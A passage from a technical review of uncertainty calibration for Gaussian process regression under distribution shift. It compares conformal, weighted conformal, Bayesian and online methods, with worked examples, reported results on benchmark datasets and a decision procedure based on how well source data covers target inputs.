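Choosing the narrowest calibrated intervals at source inputs is risky if the model will extrapolate. Suppose the held-out errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 at every distance from the training data. The narrowest calibrated intervals then have constant width, which a very short length-scale produces, and the 95% interval stays at ±0.39 however far away the target is. Holding out data helps to calibrate a GP far from its training points, as Capone and colleagues argue, but only at distances that the held-out points cover.

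Pion and Vazquez propose two corrections for functions measured without noise. The first, CPS-GP, predicts each training output from all the others and ranks the standardised error of a candidate value among the resulting errors. This gives a full predictive distribution, a staircase with one step per measurement. It is calibrated on average over datasets and over inputs from the training design, if the kernel parameters come from separate data. Splitting the data to meet that condition raised the root-mean-square error on a test function with six inputs and 60 measurements from 0.30 to between 0.38 and 1.03, depending on the split. With fewer than 39 measurements, the ends of a 95% interval can be infinite.

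Their second correction, BCR-GP, fits a generalised normal distribution to the leave-one-out errors, with one parameter for its scale and another for the heaviness of its tails. A cautious modeller can choose parameters that give the distribution a variance near the top of its posterior. The smooth result is easier to use in Bayesian optimisation than a step function, but it has no guarantee that holds without modelling assumptions. On the Goldstein-Price function with 40 measurements, the ordinary GP's 95% intervals covered 88% of the test points. CPS-GP covered 93% and the most cautious BCR-GP 95%, with intervals four to five times as wide.

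Lau and colleagues change how the posterior itself is computed. An ordinary posterior $Q$ over functions minimises

$$-\sum_i \int \log p(y_i\mid f,x_i)\,Q(df) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi),$$

where $\Pi$ is the GP prior and the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence penalises departures from it. This scores each function separately, so with enough data $Q$ concentrates on the single best one. Their predictively oriented GP moves the logarithm outside the integral,

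$$-\sum_i \log\int p(y_i\mid f,x_i)\,Q(df) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi),$$

and so scores the averaged prediction. $Q$ can then keep several functions that describe the data only in combination. In the earlier example of two functions and one unrecorded binary variable, it could give probability to both branches at every input. That could repair a shift towards inputs where the branches lie far apart, because the source contains data from both.

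Far from the data this flexibility disappears. If $\mathbf{u}$ denotes the function values at the training inputs, the predictive variance is

$$\sigma_n^2 + s_X^2(x_*) + \mathrm{Var}_{\mathbf{u}}\big[\mu_{\mathbf{u}}(x_*)\big],$$

where $\mu_{\mathbf{u}}$ and $s_X^2$ are the GP's mean and variance given those values. With a stationary kernel, $\mu_{\mathbf{u}}(x_*)$ returns to the prior mean whatever $\mathbf{u}$ is. The last term vanishes, and the variance reaches the usual ceiling, $\sigma_f^2+\sigma_n^2$. In tests on 16 UCI datasets, the method generally improved the log score, for instance from 0.18 to 0.03 on concrete (lower is better), but all the splits were random.

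| Correction | Guarantee on new source inputs | Tested under shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Conformalised GP | At least the stated coverage, on average | Yes, by Lawal and colleagues |
| Separate kernel parameters for the width (Capone and colleagues) | Each quantile within $1/(n+1)$ of its level | Not in the main experiments |
| CPS-GP (Pion and Vazquez) | Calibrated on average, with separately chosen parameters | No |
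| BCR-GP (Pion and Vazquez) | None without a model of the errors | No |
| Predictively oriented GP (Lau and colleagues) | None for coverage | No |

Pion and Vazquez define calibration relative to the training design, so their results do not cover other input distributions. If the design differs from the target distribution, they suggest reweighting the errors, which requires inputs from that distribution.

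### Weighted conformal prediction

Target inputs are often available before any outcomes. For example, an engineer may know next year's mixes but not their strength. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses these inputs to weight each held-out error.

Imagine seeing the $n$ held-out points and the new point as an unordered set, without knowing which one is new. If point $i$ is the new one, the probability density of the whole set is

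$$p_T(x_i)\prod_{j\ne i}p_S(x_j)\prod_j p(y_j\mid x_j) = w(x_i)\prod_j p_S(x_j)\,p(y_j\mid x_j).$$

Only $w(x_i)$ differs between the possibilities, so the probability that point $i$ is the new one is its share of the total weight. The method therefore sorts the held-out errors and adds up their weights until they reach 95% of the total, which includes the weight of the new point. The error at which the sum reaches 95% replaces $q$ in the conformalised GP. Coverage is then at least 95% on average over the target, provided the ratio is known and the source has some data wherever the target does. The derivation also assumes that $p(y\mid x)$ is the same for every point, so the guarantee does not hold under a conditional shift.

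The new point's own error is unknown, so its weight counts towards the total but not towards the sum. If

$$\frac{w(x_*)}{w(x_*)+\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)} > 0.05,$$

the held-out points can never reach 95%, and the interval is infinite. The method has then abstained, meaning that it declines to predict.

The milder Energy split shows how easily this happens. Weights average about 1 on the source, so 54 held-out buildings have a total weight of about 54. A new building with 40% glazing has a weight of 6.4, and its share is

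$$\frac{6.4}{54+6.4}\approx 0.11.$$

The interval for a building with 40% glazing is infinite, even though the source contains such buildings. A finite interval would require held-out buildings with a total weight of at least $19\times 6.4\approx 122$, which means about 122 buildings. A building with 25% glazing has a weight of about 1.2 and gets a finite interval. Buildings with 40% glazing make up 54% of the target, so the method should abstain on about that share.

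### How often the method abstained

Lawal and colleagues observed this rate. They estimated the weights with a classifier trained to separate source inputs from target inputs, and applied the method to a LightGBM quantile model instead of a GP. Whether an interval is infinite depends only on the weights, so a GP with the same held-out points and weights would have produced infinite intervals equally often. Its coverage on the points with finite intervals could differ.

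The table includes the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, which equals $n$ when all held-out points have equal weight and falls as the weight concentrates on a few of them.

| Dataset | Soft shift: effective sample | Soft shift: abstained | Hard shift: effective sample | Hard shift: abstained | Hard shift: coverage when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 60 | 97% | 67% |
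| Energy | 12 | 54% | 47 | 100% | – |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 46 | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 10 | 100% | – |
| Naval | 130 | 0% | 86 | 100% | – |
| C-MAPSS | 203 | 1% | 367 | 37% | 97% |
| Air Quality | 125 | 0% | 33 | 68% | 95% |

Under soft shift, abstention closely followed the effective sample size, and better weights would not have reduced it. On the six datasets where Lawal and colleagues knew the exact ratio used to make the split, the method abstained on 28% of points with exact weights and 26% with estimated ones. Most of the difference came from Concrete, where the exact weights were more uneven and gave a smaller effective sample. Reducing abstention therefore requires more held-out data in the sparse region.

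On the same six datasets, weighting raised average coverage from 91% to 95% and coverage in the worst subgroup from 83% to 92%. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the weighted method because its figures leave out the points on which it abstained.

On the five extrapolations, the method abstained on 98% of points on average. This was the right response, because the true ratio there is infinite and no finite interval has a guarantee. The effective sample size gave little warning of this. It was 86 on Naval, where the method abstained on every point. The formula includes only the weights of the held-out points, so a modeller should also check the new point's share of the total weight.

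The few intervals the method returned under extrapolation could miss the true value. On Concrete, it returned intervals for about eight specimens per run and covered 67% of them. A classifier's estimated ratio can be finite where the true ratio is infinite, so a returned interval does not prove that the new input lies within the source distribution. On C-MAPSS and Air Quality, where source and target inputs overlapped, the method often returned intervals, and their coverage was good. Since $p(y\mid x)$ had changed on both datasets, this coverage was an empirical result without a guarantee.

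### A prior that depends on the new input

Unlabelled inputs can also enter through the prior. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, note that a Bayesian neural network's posterior over its weights stays the same when an unusual input arrives. They make the prior over the weights $\theta$ depend on the training inputs and the new input $x_*$,

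$$p(\theta\mid x_{1:N},x_*) \propto \exp\int\Big[\sum_{i=1}^N\log p(y\mid x_i,\theta)+\log p(y\mid x_*,\theta)\Big]dy.$$

With two classes, the integral becomes a sum over both labels, so the term for the new input is $\log p+\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one class. This term is largest at $p=0.5$, so the prior penalises weights that make confident predictions at that input. In regression with a Gaussian likelihood and a bounded output range, the same term favours predictions near the middle of the range, which resembles a GP's return to its prior mean.

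Their method, VIDS, trains a second network to produce an approximate posterior for each new input. To imitate unknown shifts, it draws small samples from the training data, some of which differ from the full set by chance. Slavutsky and Blei prove that with enough samples, at least one will probably resemble the target distribution, if the target lies within the region the source covers. With the inputs grouped into ten bins and a tolerance of 0.2, the number of samples they prove sufficient exceeds $10^{19}$. The experiments used 10 to 30, so the proof does not explain their results.

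In a simulated regression, the source data covered inputs from 0 to 0.5 and the target data covered 0 to 1, with noise that grew with the input. VIDS had a root-mean-square error of 0.068, compared with 0.110 for DUE and 0.488 for SNGP, the two distance-preserving networks described earlier. In the plots, VIDS also appeared to follow the growing noise best. In a simulated classification task with a gap in the inputs, its calibration error was 0.011, compared with 0.034 for DUE. On the Boston, Concrete and Wine datasets, Slavutsky and Blei trained mostly on one cluster of inputs and tested mostly on another. VIDS had the lowest or a comparable prediction error on each, but they did not report coverage or any other calibration measure for these datasets.

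A GP gains less from this idea because its variance already depends on where the new input lies. Choosing a different GP prior for each target input would add no information about the function at that input.

### When the model chooses its own inputs

In design and Bayesian optimisation, the model's predictions determine which inputs are tested next. For example, an engineer fits a GP to tested mixes, then makes new ones that it predicts will be strong. The target distribution therefore depends on the training outcomes, which Fannjiang and colleagues named feedback covariate shift in 2022.

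A GP with a correct prior stays calibrated, but ordinary weighted conformal prediction loses its guarantee. Its derivation assumes that $p_T$ would stay fixed if the new point were exchanged with a held-out one. Here, moving a measured mix out of the training set changes the GP, which changes $p_T$, the probability of choosing each mix.

Fannjiang and colleagues therefore recompute the weights for every exchange. For a chosen input $x_*$ and a candidate outcome $y$, the procedure is:

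1. Add $(x_*,y)$ to the training data, which gives $n+1$ points.
2. Leave out each point $i$ in turn and refit the model to the other $n$.
3. Compute the error of the refitted model at point $i$, and the weight $w_i=p_T(x_i;D_{-i})/p_S(x_i)$. The numerator is the probability density with which the design rule would choose $x_i$ after training on $D_{-i}$, the other $n$ points.
4. Keep $y$ in the prediction set if the error at $x_*$ is within the weighted 95% quantile of all the errors.

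The resulting set contains the true outcome with probability at least 0.95. If the kernel parameters are fixed, refitting the GP takes little computation because each leave-one-out error is a linear function of $y$.

The modeller has to know both the original sampling distribution and the design rule, and the rule needs some randomness. If it always picks the mix with the highest prediction, the tested mixes usually have zero weight and the prediction set is infinite. Strong selection can also make the set infinite. Suppose the predicted strengths of 100 tested mixes follow a standard normal distribution, and the rule multiplies the chance of choosing a mix by $e^{\lambda\mu}$, where $\mu$ is its predicted strength. If we ignore the changes from refitting, a mix predicted to be two standard deviations above average has 4.3% of the total weight for $\lambda=1$, which gives a finite set, and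 6.9% for $\lambda=2$, which gives an infinite one.

When inputs are chosen over many rounds, Pion and Vazquez suggest recalibrating periodically, with weights that map the inputs chosen so far to the distribution of interest. Neither approach helps if the selection also uses outcomes the model has not seen.

### Using labelled target outcomes

A modeller who has labels from the target can use them to conformalise the GP. The procedure is the same as on source data, but the guarantee now applies to further points from the same target, even after a conditional shift. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 independent labels. With exactly 19, the factor $q$ is the largest standardised error, and there is a 10% chance that coverage on later points will be below 89%. With 99 labels, the standard deviation of the coverage falls to about 2 percentage points.

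If the target keeps changing, online conformal prediction updates the intervals as outcomes arrive. The method that Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021 starts with a permitted miss rate $\alpha_1=0.05$ and after each outcome sets

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(0.05-m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $\alpha$ and widens the next interval. Adding up these steps over $T$ outcomes gives

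$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T m_t = 0.05+\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

Once $\alpha$ falls below zero, the interval is infinite and cannot miss, so $\alpha$ never falls below $-\gamma$. After $T$ outcomes, the miss rate therefore exceeds 5% by at most $(0.05+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$. For $\gamma=0.01$, this bound is 6 percentage points after 100 outcomes and 1 point after 600. It holds without any assumption about the shift, but it only limits the average miss rate over time. The method can satisfy the bound with a run of infinite intervals, and it may still miss repeatedly on one kind of input.

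Lawal and colleagues suggest Air Quality as a natural test. The GP's intervals miss about 30% of the time there, so with $\gamma=0.01$, $\alpha$ would fall from 0.05 to zero in about 20 hours unless the wider intervals reduced the misses first. Each hourly update needs a reading from a reference analyser beside the low-cost sensor, but the sensor may be there to replace that analyser. For one-year concrete strength, each correction would come a year after the prediction.

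### Adding measurements and physical knowledge

Labels can also serve as training data for the GP, which improves the mean as well as the interval width. In the earlier example of the rising line, the GP was trained only on the value 0 at the origin and predicted 0 ± 1.95 at two length-scales, where the true value is 3.0. Adding a measurement at two length-scales changes that prediction to 2.97 ± 0.28. Halfway between the two measurements, the prediction becomes 1.59 ± 1.19, where the true value is 1.5. At three length-scales the GP predicts 1.83 ± 1.57, and its interval still excludes the true value of 4.5, so the measurements have to extend as far as the inputs where the GP will be used.

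For fixed kernel parameters, the variance does not depend on outcomes, so the modeller can plan several measurements before making any. The simplest plan is to add the target input with the highest variance, recalculate the variances, and repeat. When many inputs have almost the same variance, as happens far from the data, a better choice is the input that most reduces the average variance over the target. The modeller should keep some labelled target points out of the training set, because coverage cannot be tested fairly on measurements the GP has already fitted.

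If no measurement is possible, knowledge of the process has to supply the trend. The modeller can write the prior mean as $\beta h(x)$, where $h$ is a known shape, such as a straight line or a hardening curve, and $\beta$ is an unknown coefficient. With a very wide prior on $\beta$, the posterior variance becomes

$$v(x_*)+\frac{\big(h(x_*)-\mathbf{k}_*^\top A^{-1}\mathbf{h}\big)^2}{\mathbf{h}^\top A^{-1}\mathbf{h}},$$

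where $A=K+\sigma_n^2I$ and $\mathbf{h}$ lists the values of $h$ at the training inputs. The added term is the uncertainty about the trend, and it keeps growing if $h$ does.

With the three measurements of the line at −2, −1 and 0, the squared exponential GP without a trend predicted 0.04 ± 1.94 at $d=2$. With a linear mean of unknown slope, it predicts 3.0 ± 2.7. This interval is much wider than the purely linear kernel's 2.98 ± 0.47 because the GP still allows departures from the line. It contains the true value if the line continues, but not if the function stops rising at the origin and stays at 0, since the interval runs from 0.3 to 5.7.

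Weaker knowledge also helps, and Lawal and colleagues mention monotonicity, known asymptotes and conservation laws. For example, if heating load can only rise with glazing, a prediction for 40% glazing should not fall below the same building's load at 25%. On Energy, the GP's average prediction at 40% glazing was below the average the trees had learned at 25%, so this constraint would probably have raised it, though not necessarily to the true value.

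### What to do when the model declines

An ordinary GP makes a prediction at every input, because its variance is finite everywhere. A modeller can add a rule for declining to predict, such as when the posterior variance exceeds half the signal variance. In the one-measurement model, this rule applies to inputs more than 0.83 length-scales from the measurement. An error in the length-scale makes this cutoff wrong too, so the modeller should check the rule with every kernel that fits the source data about equally well.

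When a model abstains, someone else has to make the decision. Lawal and colleagues list the options as a conservative default, an engineering margin, human review and a new measurement. They recommend reporting the abstention rate alongside coverage. If we count abstentions on Concrete as infinite intervals, which always contain the outcome, coverage rises from 67% to 99%. That meets the 95% requirement, but an infinite interval doesn't help an engineer who has to approve a mix.

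### Choosing a remedy by overlap

The choice of remedy depends mainly on how well the source covers the target inputs.

1. **Check whether $p(y\mid x)$ could have changed.** If a supplier, sensor or failure mode is new and no input records it, overlap is irrelevant. Collect target labels and conformalise on them, or update online if outcomes arrive quickly.
2. **Measure the overlap.** Train a classifier to separate source from target inputs, convert its probabilities into density ratios, and compute each target input's share of the total weight. Also compare the range of each input and the distance to the nearest training point, because the classifier can give finite ratios outside the source.
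3. **If the ratio stays below about 2,** conformalise the GP on held-out source data, split by engine, batch or other unit. A 95% interval then keeps at least 90% average coverage on the target.
4. **If the ratio is larger but no input's share exceeds 5%,** use weighted conformal prediction and report the effective sample size.
5. **If some shares exceed 5% although the source has data there,** hold out more points from that region, accept a lower confidence level, or decline those inputs.
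6. **If the source has no data near the target,** do not rely on any correction fitted to the source. Put a known trend into the mean, compare several kernels, and measure at the target inputs that reduce the variance most. Decline the inputs for which neither a measurement nor a defensible trend is available.
7. **If the model chooses the inputs,** use a randomised rule with known probabilities and the weights for feedback covariate shift. Otherwise, measure a random sample of the chosen inputs in each round and recalibrate on those before relying on the intervals for the rest.
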